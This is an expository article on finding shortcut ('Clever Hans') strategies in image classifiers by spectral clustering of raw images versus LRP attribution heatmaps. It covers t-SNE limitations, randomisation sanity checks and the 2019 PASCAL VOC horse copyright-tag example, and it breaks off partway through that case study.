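# Clustering raw images or attribution heatmaps: what each shows about an image classifier

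## Heatmaps, spectral clustering and the choice of what to cluster

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "horse" or "aeroplane". Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of right answers on test images kept out of training, but accuracy doesn't show how the classifier reaches those answers. One way to find out is to sort a large collection of images into groups, so that a person can look at a few examples from each group instead of every image. The sorting can use the images themselves or their attribution heatmaps. An attribution heatmap gives each pixel or region of an image a score for how much it contributed to the classifier's output.

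Accuracy misleads most easily when the test images share the quirks of the training images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that they usually do, because both sets tend to come from the same source. A classifier that relies on a quirk of that source therefore keeps its high score until somebody uses it elsewhere. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays by relying on markers that differed from hospital to hospital. The markers helped predict the diagnosis because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a January 2026 review, lists background textures, watermarks and scanner properties among the features that classifiers have exploited in this way.

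A strategy is a recurring way in which a classifier reaches a decision, and one classifier can have several, even for a single class. A Clever Hans strategy gives right answers by using a confounder, a feature that correlates with the class in the data but is not part of what defines the class. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact watching its trainer's reactions. The best-known example in machine learning is a classifier that recognised some horse photographs by a copyright tag, which *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) made famous.

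A single heatmap can expose a Clever Hans strategy if it comes from an image on which the classifier uses that strategy. Sensible-looking heatmaps are much weaker evidence that no such strategy exists because, as Delzer and Bender note, many images do not contain the confounder, and on those the classifier may well use the features it should. Someone who does not know in advance what the confounder is would have to read a great many heatmaps before ruling one out. Clustering is meant to shorten that work. *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, a page from Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where several of the people behind the 2019 work are based, describes reading thousands or even millions of explanations as "a tiring and laborious process".

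### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The relevance of a pixel, a region or a unit inside the network is the score that a heatmap gives it. One simple way to compute it, among many, is to slide a grey patch across the image and record how far the classifier's score drops at each position. Most work on clustering heatmaps has instead used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

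A neural network computes its score in layers. Each unit takes the outputs (activations) of units in the layer below, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. LRP runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the output score $f(x)$ for an image $x$, treats that number as an amount to share out, and passes it down layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same all the way:

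$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

Conservation alone does not determine a heatmap, since there are endless ways to split a number into parts. Bach and colleagues give an example that obeys the rule and is still useless: every pixel gets the same sign as the final score, so nothing in the image can ever count against a positive decision. A further rule has to fix the shares. In the basic version, each unit $j$ hands its relevance down in proportion to what the lower units contributed to it:

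$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of the lower unit and $w_{ij}$ the weight on its connection to $j$.

Suppose a unit has relevance 4 and two lower units, A and B, feed into it, with no bias. A has activation 2 and weight 1.5, so it contributes 3. B has activation 1 and weight −1, so it contributes −1. The contributions add up to 2. A therefore receives 3/2 × 4 = 6 and B receives −1/2 × 4 = −2, which add up to the original 4. LRP repeats this for every unit in the layer, adds up what each lower unit receives from all the units above it, and moves on to the next layer down.

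The formula gives absurdly large values when contributions nearly cancel. If A contributed 3 and B −2.9, the sum would be 0.1, and the two units would receive 120 and −116, which still total 4. One remedy is to add a small constant, the stabiliser, to the denominator. A stabiliser of 0.1 would reduce the values to 60 and −58, but half the relevance would be lost. Biases also absorb some relevance. Bach and colleagues also describe a variant that distributes positive and negative contributions separately and so needs no stabiliser. The total is therefore sometimes conserved only approximately, and the heatmap depends on the variant used.

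The clustering of heatmaps depends even more on the choice of LRP over some other attribution method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both methods put the features in the same order. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Any groups found among heatmaps therefore depend on how the chosen method assigns relevance, and another method could group the same classifier's decisions differently.

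### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering links similar items in a graph, then groups them using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from that graph. The standard account is von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007).

The procedure needs each item as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A 20 by 20 grid of values, for instance, becomes a list of 400 numbers. The procedure then computes the distance between every pair of vectors, usually the Euclidean distance $\|x_i - x_j\|$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each position.

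Distances then become affinities. An affinity $w_{ij}$ is a number that says how similar two items are, and it serves as the weight of the link between them. In a nearest-neighbour graph, two items get a link of weight 1 if either is among the $k$ closest items to the other, and no link otherwise. A Gaussian affinity falls off smoothly with distance instead:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

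The Gaussian width $\sigma$ determines which items count as close. Two items at a distance of $\sigma$ have an affinity of about 0.61, and at three times that distance it is about 0.01. Some implementations use Gaussian weights only on the nearest-neighbour links. In either case, the affinities mostly record which items are near each other, and large distances have little effect.

The degree of an item is the sum of the weights on its links, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$. The degree matrix $D$ has these sums on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With $W$ for the matrix of affinities and $I$ for the identity matrix, the normalised graph Laplacian is

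$$L_{\mathrm{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

A closely related version, $L_{\mathrm{rw}} = I - D^{-1}W$, has the same eigenvalues. (An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor.)

It is not obvious why this matrix should know anything about groups. The reason is easiest to see in the unnormalised Laplacian, $L = D - W$. Give every item $i$ a number $f_i$, and collect the numbers in a vector $f$. Then

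$$f^\top L f = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2$$

The right-hand side penalises giving different numbers to linked items, and the penalty grows with the strength of the link. It is zero only if the numbers are constant within each connected piece of the graph. A graph in three separate pieces has three independent ways to do this, so exactly three of its eigenvalues are zero. The normalised versions have the same property. Real data rarely fall into separate pieces, but if only weak links join the groups, the corresponding eigenvalues stay close to zero and their eigenvectors stay nearly constant within each group.

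An example with four items, P, Q, R and S, shows how the method works. P and Q are linked with weight 1, as are R and S, and a weak link of weight 0.1 joins Q and R. The eigenvalues of $L_{\mathrm{rw}}$ are 0, 0.09, 1.91 and 2. The large jump between the second and third is called an eigengap, and the number of small eigenvalues before it is usually taken as the number of groups, here two. The eigenvector for 0 gives every item the value 1, and the eigenvector for 0.09 gives P, Q, R and S the values 1, 0.91, −0.91 and −1.

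The two eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix, and each item's row of two numbers gives its new coordinates. The last step applies k-means to these rows. K-means places a chosen number of centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. In the example, it groups P with Q and R with S. (With $L_{\mathrm{sym}}$, a common version of spectral clustering first scales every row to length 1.) K-means could also run on the original vectors, but it would look for compact, roughly round clusters. Spectral clustering can also find long or curved clusters, provided that a chain of near neighbours connects the points in each one.

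If the link between Q and R is as strong as the others, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The largest jump is still in the same place, but it shrinks from about 1.8 to 1, so it is less clear that there are two groups. Von Luxburg's illustration uses 200 numbers drawn from four bell curves. When the curves are well apart, there is a gap after the fourth eigenvalue. As the curves widen, the gap becomes less clear and eventually disappears. By then, a person looking at the histogram could not tell how many groups there are either.

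Later theory gives the eigengap more support. *On Learning the Structure of Clusters in Graphs* (2022) presents theorems based on a closely related measure of how cleanly a graph splits into $k$ clusters. When this measure is high enough, the eigenvectors lie close to the true cluster memberships, and k-means can misplace only a limited number of items. These guarantees take the graph as given, but von Luxburg warns that the results can be quite sensitive to how the graph is built and that the rules of thumb for building it have no firm theoretical basis. With too few neighbours per item, for example, the graph splits into disconnected pieces, which the algorithm returns as clusters. A gap is therefore good evidence that the graph contains separate groups, but weaker evidence that the data does.

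### What a t-SNE picture adds

Published cluster analyses often include a scatter plot that places similar items together in groups, usually made with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) describes how the method computes one set of pairwise similarities from the original vectors and another from the positions of points on the page, and moves the points to make the two sets match as closely as it can. The plot makes a large collection easier to explore, because a person can pick out a group and look at the images in it.

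The plot is much less useful as evidence that groups exist. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that for any clustered dataset there is an impostor dataset, with clusters as weakly separated as one likes, that has exactly the same possible t-SNE outputs. This is possible because adding the same constant to all the squared distances doesn't change t-SNE's output. A large constant makes every item almost equally far from every other but leaves the plot unchanged. They built such an impostor for a real set of 2,638 cells, and the two plots were hard to tell apart.

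Their results on outliers matter more for finding rare strategies. A t-SNE plot cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments it often placed distant outliers inside the main clusters. A few images that the classifier treats unusually could be hidden this way. Li and Mossel show that, for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the arrangement that scores best under t-SNE's own criterion squeezes nearly all of them into a tiny region, although in practice the algorithm may stop at a better-looking arrangement. The islands in a plot can still be meaningful, since earlier theorems show that sufficiently well-separated, round clusters in the data do appear as clusters in the plot. However, an island in the plot is not enough to establish that the data contains a cluster.

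A t-SNE plot whose islands match the groups from spectral clustering does little to confirm those groups, because the two methods are not independent. Mathematicians have shown that the opening phase of t-SNE behaves like spectral clustering, and Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the distances for their plots from the same affinity matrix that they had used for the clustering. We should therefore more or less expect the two to agree, whatever the data look like.

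### Spectral Relevance Analysis as a procedure

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) is the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed in 2019 for finding a classifier's strategies by applying spectral clustering to heatmaps. It runs in this order:

1. Take the images of one class and compute an LRP heatmap for each, with respect to that class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a regular grid over each one and added up the relevance in every cell, which gave 20 by 20 values per image. Adding up keeps the total relevance intact, and the smaller vectors make the clustering faster and more robust.
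3. Cluster the shrunken heatmaps. The 2019 settings were a nearest-neighbour graph, with $k$ equal to the logarithm of the number of images (about six neighbours for 300 images), and the normalised Laplacian $L_{\mathrm{sym}}$.
4. Read the eigengap. A large one suggests that the heatmaps fall into well-separated groups, and so that the class deserves a closer look.
5. Inspect the groups, heatmaps and images together, and work out what the members of each have in common.

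A t-SNE plot is optional. Step 1 is restricted to one class because the aim is to find the different ways the classifier arrives at the same answer. The *Example Project* of CoRelAy, a software library for building such pipelines, notes that one can also group the heatmaps by predicted class to study the classifier's mistakes.

Lapuschkin and colleagues call the method semi-automated, and a person still has much to do. Somebody has to choose the neighbourhood size and the number of clusters. CoRelAy's defaults are ten neighbours and two clusters, but its worked example runs k-means with two, three, four and five clusters and leaves the user to compare the results. Most importantly, the algorithm doesn't interpret the groups. It can return forty images with similar heatmaps, but somebody who knows the subject has to decide whether the images share a legitimate feature of the class, a confounder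 or nothing of interest.

Only step 1 involves heatmaps. Von Luxburg describes the data points of spectral clustering as "arbitrary objects", and the algorithm receives only a table of their pairwise similarities. One can skip the LRP computation, shrink the photographs to 20 by 20 pixels, and run the remaining steps unchanged. The choice of what to cluster is therefore separate from the choice of how to cluster it. Lapuschkin and colleagues chose heatmaps because they wanted to study the classifier's behaviour. Clustering raw images does not involve the classifier, so the same photographs would produce identical groups for two classifiers with entirely different strategies.

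That is a reason to prefer heatmaps, but it leaves open what kind of groups they produce. Spectral clustering puts two items together when the distance between their vectors is small, or when a chain of small distances connects them. The groups therefore depend on what two photographs, or two heatmaps, must have in common for their vectors to be close.

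## Why pixel distances follow colour and heatmap distances follow location

Spectral clustering uses the same Euclidean distance for photographs and heatmaps, but the groups differ because the values are distributed differently. A photograph has a brightness value in every cell, while a typical heatmap has large values in a few cells and values close to zero in the rest.

### Photographs

Take two greyscale photographs $x$ and $y$ with $d$ pixels each, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Write $m_x$ and $m_y$ for their mean brightness, and $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$ for what remains of each after subtracting its mean from every pixel. The squared distance then splits into two parts:

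$$\|x - y\|^2 = d\,(m_x - m_y)^2 + \|\tilde{x} - \tilde{y}\|^2$$

The cross term is zero because the values in a mean-subtracted image sum to zero. The first part depends only on the photographs' overall brightness, and the second compares how light and dark are arranged. In colour photographs the split applies to each of the red, green and blue channels, so the first part compares average colours, and a blue sky can be far from a green meadow that is equally bright.

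A small object has little influence on this sum. If two photographs differ by $\delta$ over a fraction $p$ of their pixels, those pixels contribute $p\,d\,\delta^2$. A tag that covers 1% of the image, black in one photograph and white in the other, adds $0.01d$. A background that covers 90% of the image adds as much if it differs by about a tenth of the range from black to white. A change in weather or exposure can easily cause a difference of that size.

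The second part of the formula captures coarse layout. Two landscapes with a light sky over dark ground agree in most pixels after mean subtraction, even if their horizons are at slightly different heights. But a small shift in fine texture can produce a large distance. Suppose one image has stripes one pixel wide that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, and a second image has the same stripes shifted by one pixel. Every pixel differs by 0.2, so the squared distance is $0.04d$. The squared distance from either image to a plain grey one with the value 0.5 everywhere is $0.01d$, so the striped image is closer to plain grey than to its shifted copy. The effect is weaker for irregular textures such as grass, but two patches of grass that don't line up are still about as far apart as grass and any unrelated texture of equal contrast.

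Shrinking the photographs to a coarse grid averages away most of the texture and leaves colour and broad layout. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020) object to this in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, arguing that shrinking close-up photographs of skin lesions would remove tiny diagnostic details and leave the general colours, which are similar for every lesion.

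### Heatmaps

For two heatmaps $r$ and $s$, a different expansion of the same distance is more useful:

$$\|r - s\|^2 = \|r\|^2 + \|s\|^2 - 2\sum_i r_i s_i$$

The first two terms each depend on only one heatmap. The last term, twice the overlap, depends on both, and only cells where both heatmaps have relevance contribute to it. The expansion also holds for photographs, but they have positive values almost everywhere and so always overlap.

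If two heatmaps have no non-zero cells in common, their overlap is zero and the distance between them depends only on their norms. The distance is then the same whether the hot spots lie in neighbouring cells or in opposite corners, and whether or not they cover the same feature. For example, if a classifier relies on a wheel at the left edge of one photograph and a wheel at the right edge of another, the two heatmaps will be as far apart as if it had relied on a wheel and a face. Conversely, a copyright tag and a tuft of grass in the same corner can produce nearly identical heatmaps. This dependence on location matters most for features that can appear anywhere in the image.

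Real hot spots usually cover several cells, so the distance between two heatmaps grows as their hot spots move apart, then stays constant once the hot spots no longer overlap. Spectral clustering also joins items through chains of near neighbours, so it can group two heatmaps whose hot spots are far apart if other heatmaps have hot spots in between. A class whose hot spots are spread evenly over the image may therefore show no eigengap, even if the classifier's strategy is consistent.

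Pooling heatmaps to a coarser grid makes the distances between them less sensitive to small shifts in position. Suppose two heatmaps of 200 by 200 pixels each have a single hot pixel with relevance 1, and these pixels are seven pixels apart. At full resolution, the squared distance between the heatmaps is 2. Summing the relevance in each cell of a 20 by 20 grid reduces the distance to 0 if both hot pixels fall into the same 10 by 10 pixel cell, but leaves it at 2 if a cell boundary runs between them. Lapuschkin and colleagues got qualitatively the same results with grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 cells. A cell of the coarsest grid spans a fifth of the image's width, so the main groups can't have depended on fine differences in position.

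### Four small images

Four images of 4 by 4 pixels show both tendencies. Two have a light background (0.9) and two have a dark one (0.2). Each image contains a one-pixel grey tag (0.5), which is at position A in one light and one dark image and at position B in the other two. The classifier relies entirely on the tag, so each heatmap has relevance 1 at the tag and 0 elsewhere. The affinities come from the Gaussian formula with $\sigma = 1$.

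| Pair of images | Squared distance, photographs | Affinity, photographs | Squared distance, heatmaps | Affinity, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both light, tags at A and B | 0.32 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.37 |
| Both dark, tags at A and B | 0.18 | 0.91 | 2 | 0.37 |
| Light and dark, tags in the same position | 7.35 | 0.025 | 0 | 1 |
| Light and dark, tags at A and B | 7.11 | 0.029 | 2 | 0.37 |

The difference in mean brightness accounts for 6.89 of both the 7.35 and the 7.11. A light and a dark photograph are even slightly further apart when their tags share a position. The grey of the tag lies between the two backgrounds, so when the tags are in different places, each one reduces a difference that would otherwise be 0.7.

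For the photographs, the eigenvalues of $L_{\mathrm{rw}}$ are 0, 0.12, 1.94 and 1.95. The gap after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. The second eigenvector is 1 for both light images and −0.94 for both dark images, so k-means separates light from dark. For the heatmaps, the second eigenvector is 1 for the two images with the tag at A and −1 for the two with the tag at B, so k-means separates them by position.

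The heatmap eigenvalues are less clearly separated: 0, 0.85, 1.58 and 1.58. The largest gap comes after the first, so the eigengap would indicate a single group, although the second eigenvector already contains the right split. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.07, 1.96 and 1.96, and the largest gap clearly comes after the second, which indicates two groups. A width $\sigma$ that suits one kind of data can therefore hide the groups in another.

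### Raw-image clusters are the same for every classifier

The photograph columns of the table would be the same for any classifier, unless the user selected the photographs using the classifier's output, for example by predicted class. A cluster of photographs can therefore suggest a confounder, but gives no evidence that a classifier uses it.

Heatmaps of the same photograph can differ. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) applied SpRAy to many heatmaps of one picture of a pair of trousers. They used a Bayesian neural network trained on small pictures of clothes. Such a network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, so many different networks can be drawn from it. They computed a heatmap from each draw and sorted the heatmaps into seven clusters with visibly different averages. The clusters don't necessarily represent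 seven strategies, since k-means will divide almost any data into as many groups as the user requests. But the variation must have come from the networks, because the photograph was always the same and every pixel distance would have been zero.

### How image content gets into heatmaps

The example used an idealised heatmap in which relevance depended only on the position of the tag. In practice, many heatmaps contain the image itself as a factor. The clearest case is gradient-times-input, which gives each pixel the relevance

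$$R_p = x_p\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}$$

where the gradient $\partial f / \partial x_p$ is the rate at which the score changes as pixel $p$ gets brighter. Basic LRP gives exactly this product in networks without biases whose units use the ReLU function, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) counts basic LRP among the gradient-based methods for this reason.

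A pixel with the value zero therefore gets no relevance, whatever the classifier does with it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had to work around this when they made heatmaps for a network that plays video games on a black background. Their LRP variant would have given the background no relevance, so in the lowest layer they used a rule that distributes relevance by squared weights and ignores the pixel values.

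The effect on clustering is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $f(x) = \sum_p w_p x_p$. The relevance of pixel $p$ is then $w_p x_p$, and the squared distance between the heatmaps of two images is

$$\sum_p w_p^2\,(x_p - y_p)^2$$

This heatmap distance is the raw pixel distance with each pixel weighted by the square of the classifier's weight. If the large weights are all in one corner, the distance depends almost entirely on that corner, as it should. If the weights are of similar size everywhere, the heatmaps fall into the same groups as the photographs, which is correct for a classifier that relies on overall brightness. However, weights drawn at random from one distribution have much the same effect on average, even though a classifier with random weights has learned nothing.

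Deep networks are not linear, so their gradients change from image to image. This can separate the heatmaps of similar photographs or bring together those of different ones. The formula therefore describes a tendency, and its strength has to be measured case by case. In one 2026 study, the clusters of heatmaps followed background colour.

### Randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the standard test of whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. ("Saliency map" is another name for an attribution heatmap.) They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. A method that explains the network should give very different heatmaps without the learned weights. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which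 it could only memorise, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over progressively stronger versions of the image, gave a mixed result. In the heatmaps of a photograph of a junco, the outline of the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The rank correlation with the original heatmap stayed high for absolute values but fell to zero almost immediately for signed values. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) also found that the bird remained visible in gradient-times-input heatmaps whichever layer it randomised.

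Adebayo and colleagues traced the outline to multiplication by the input. When they multiplied the same image by two different random vectors, the structure of the image dominated both products, especially for sparse images such as handwritten digits, where most pixels are zero. They note that the basic form of LRP approximates the product of the gradient and the input.

Later work has made the test harder to interpret. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that a method can do well by producing noise, because two noisy heatmaps never resemble each other. They also argued that heatmaps should stay partly similar after randomisation. If a network's lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so the lake should be irrelevant both before and after the upper layers are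 randomised. When they tested VGG-16, an image network from 2014, and left the layers up to the twelfth untouched, uniform areas such as water and grass did stay irrelevant. Several LRP variants also clearly outperformed the gradient methods in a test that covers up parts of the image and measures the effect on the score, although they had done worse under randomisation. Several of the researchers had developed LRP and so had an interest in the outcome, but they proved the point about noise mathematically.

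The choice of task matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, even guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different heatmaps for trained and random networks.

The objection about untouched lower layers is much weaker when the test randomises the whole network. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) replaced the weights of almost every layer in three networks and used 565 test images. The table gives the rank correlation between the absolute relevance before and after randomisation, where 0 means that none of the original order remains.

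| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| LRP with a stabiliser | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.165 |
| LRP with extra weight on positive contributions | 0.092 | 0.254 | 0.027 |

LRP heatmaps thus lose most of their pattern without the learned weights in these layers, but they keep some of it, and how much they keep depends on the LRP variant and the network. Methods that score whole regions instead of pixels first cut the photograph into patches along its visible edges. These patches don't depend on the weights, so the heatmaps kept about 0.86 of their edge pattern on two of the networks.

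The same work also compared the backward calculations, the routes by which relevance passes down through the network. These changed almost completely under randomisation, even where the heatmaps remained similar. The last step, which reduces the calculation to one number per pixel, apparently loses much of the information about the classifier, and SpRAy clusters only those numbers.

Other variants of LRP are less sensitive. *Hidden Monotonicity*, also from 2026, randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that heatmaps from a variant called SplitLRP kept a rank correlation of about 1.00. *When Explanations Lie* offers an explanation for a larger family of variants that distribute positive and negative contributions separately. Passing relevance down through many layers multiplies many matrices, and with these rules the product approaches a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix turns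 every input into a multiple of the same vector, so changing the relevance at the top changes the heatmap's strength but not its pattern. This happened with the most common setting, which counts positive contributions twice and negative ones once. Lapuschkin and colleagues used that setting for their photograph-classifying neural network in 2019. These heatmaps still depend on the classifier through its lower layers, but they may show what those layers respond to more than what decides between the classes.

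Image content does not always carry over into the heatmap. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which examines neural networks that model the Earth's weather and climate, compared each heatmap with both the input and the heatmap of a randomised network. Gradient-times-input did well in these tests. Results for photographs are more mixed, even for methods that passed in 2018. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, heatmaps made by averaging gradients over noisy copies of a leaf photograph still had a correlation of 0.75 with the original heatmaps after the final layer's weights were randomised. The correlation was 0.39 for Grad-CAM, which reads a coarse heatmap from one of the last layers.

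All these tests are limited for clustering because they compare heatmaps of one image from two networks, whereas clustering compares heatmaps of many images from one network. Random weights scramble the signs, so the signed correlation with the old heatmap drops to zero and the method passes. But in the formula for linear classifiers, the distances among the new heatmaps depend on the squared weights, which don't retain the signs, so these distances can still follow the photographs. Sarpong and Commey call passing necessary but not sufficient. A more direct test would be to cluster the heatmaps of a randomised network and check whether the same groups return.

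### Scaling and sign

The values in an LRP heatmap add up to the classifier's score, at least approximately, so a confident decision produces larger values than a less confident one. Two heatmaps with a single hot spot in the same cell, one of strength 1 and the other of strength 3, have a squared distance of 4, twice the squared distance between two heatmaps with hot spots of strength 1 in different cells. Without rescaling, clustering may therefore group images by the classifier's confidence instead of by the location of the hot spots.

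There are several ways to rescale, and they treat spread-out heatmaps very differently. Compare concentrated heatmaps, which have all their relevance in one cell, with diffuse ones, which spread it evenly over ten cells. If no two of them overlap, the squared distances are:

| Every heatmap rescaled to | Two concentrated | One of each | Two diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| a total of 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
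| a largest value of 1 | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| a vector length of 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When heatmaps are scaled to a fixed total, diffuse ones form a tight cluster even though they have no location in common, and an analyst could mistake their lack of focus for a shared strategy. When they are scaled to a fixed maximum, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did to display their video-game heatmaps, the same heatmaps scatter. Scaling to a fixed length removes this effect. All three methods can also give a weak, mostly noisy heatmap as much weight as a strong one, and fixing the total fails when positive and negative relevance nearly cancel.

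Whether to keep the signs of the relevance values is a similar choice. A hot spot of +1 and one of −1 in the same cell have a squared distance of 4, so evidence for and against the class in one place counts as more different than two pieces of positive evidence in different places. Taking absolute values reduces the distance to 0, which makes sense if the question is only where the classifier finds evidence. It also removes the signs, which changed most under randomisation in the 2018 tests, but keeps the outline of the image. If pooling comes before taking absolute values, relevance of +3 and −3 in the same cell cancels out, and the cell looks the same as an empty one.

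Smooth heatmaps without negative values can also be close together even when their peaks are in different places. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports on a medical image classifier that produces such heatmaps itself. Heatmaps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means the same direction, but the top tenth of their patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, or 0.074 here, on a scale that runs up to 2 for non-negative heatmaps. Spectral clustering would treat the two as close neighbours because their shared low, even relevance outweighs their differing peaks. Mean brightness has the same effect in photographs. Subtracting each heatmap's mean before scaling it to length 1 removes the effect.

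## The 2019 comparison on photographs and video games

When Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced SpRAy in 2019, they clustered raw images as well as attribution heatmaps. The raw-image clustering was a side issue for them, mentioned in one sentence of the main text, with the results in the supplement. But they used the same procedure on both, so the results show what difference the choice of data makes.

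The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 images that researchers had long used as a benchmark for classifiers. It has 20 classes, including horses, boats, aeroplanes and sofas, and a photograph can belong to more than one. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers, a deep neural network and an older type that uses Fisher vectors, on the test images of one class at a time.

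### The Fisher vector classifier

A Fisher vector classifier describes an image by the kinds of small patches it contains, with only rough information about where they are. The version in the comparison works in four steps:

1. It converts the photograph to greyscale and covers it with a dense grid of small patches in four sizes. For each patch it computes a SIFT descriptor, a list of 128 numbers that records how strongly the brightness changes in different directions, and compresses the list to 80 numbers.
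2. It compares each patch with 256 typical kinds of patch, which it has learned from the training images. Each kind has a mean and a spread for each of the 80 numbers.
3. It averages the results of these comparisons over all the patches in an area of the image. It does this for eight areas: the whole image, three strips and four quarters.
4. It rescales the averages and adds them up, using a set of learned weights for each class. The sum is the score for that class.

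Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, give the formulas for the comparison with typical patches. For a patch with descriptor $l$ and a typical kind $k$, the most important one is

$$\Psi_{\mu_k}(l) = \frac{\gamma_k(l)}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\cdot\frac{l-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and spread of kind $k$, and $\pi_k$ is its share of all patches. The factor $\gamma_k(l)$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the patch belongs to that kind. The formula gives 80 numbers that describe how the patch deviates from the typical patch of that kind. A second formula gives 80 more for the squared deviations, and a third gives one for the degree of membership.

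A photograph becomes a list of about 330,000 numbers, with 161 for each of 256 kinds in each of eight areas. Because each area has its own numbers, the classifier can learn a large weight for a texture in the bottom left quarter and a different weight for the same texture in the top right.

The same paper extended LRP to this classifier. Relevance passes from the score to the 330,000 numbers, then to the patches in proportion to what each contributed, and finally to each patch's pixels in equal shares. The equal shares make these heatmaps blurrier than those of a neural network.

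### The deep network and the clustering set-up

The deep network had first learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues then trained it further on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes. The network accepts only square images, so they scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and padded it to a square by repeating the pixels at its edges. The network received a 227-by-227-pixel square taken from the result.

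The table gives the average precision of both classifiers for some classes. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks the test images by their score for a class. It reaches 100% only if every image of the class ranks above all the others.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
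| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

For the clustering, Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank both the photographs and the heatmaps to 20 by 20 values and linked each item to its nearest neighbours. A nearest-neighbour graph suits this comparison because it doesn't require a Gaussian width $\sigma$ that fits both kinds of data. Weighting the links by distance, instead of giving them all a weight of 1, changed the eigenvalues only slightly.

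Shrinking the images gave heatmaps an advantage, because it averaged the pixels of the photographs but summed the relevance in the heatmaps. A small tag almost vanishes from a photograph shrunk to 20 by 20 pixels, while the heatmap keeps all of the tag's relevance. This advantage was apparently not decisive, since using a finer grid of 50 by 50 did not change the overall result.

### Horses

The two classifiers recognise horses almost equally well, but in different ways. The network's heatmaps highlight the horse and its rider. Many of the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps have most of their relevance in the bottom left corner, where the photograph has a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs have such a tag at the bottom or bottom left. The tagged photographs all come from one online collection of horse pictures, and apparently nobody had noticed the tags in all the years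 the benchmark had been in use.

Bach and colleagues had found the tag in their 2015 paper without clustering, by looking at single heatmaps and the average heatmap of the horse class. Several of them also worked on the 2019 study, so they knew what the clustering should find. The horse class therefore tests whether clustering can recover a known confounder.

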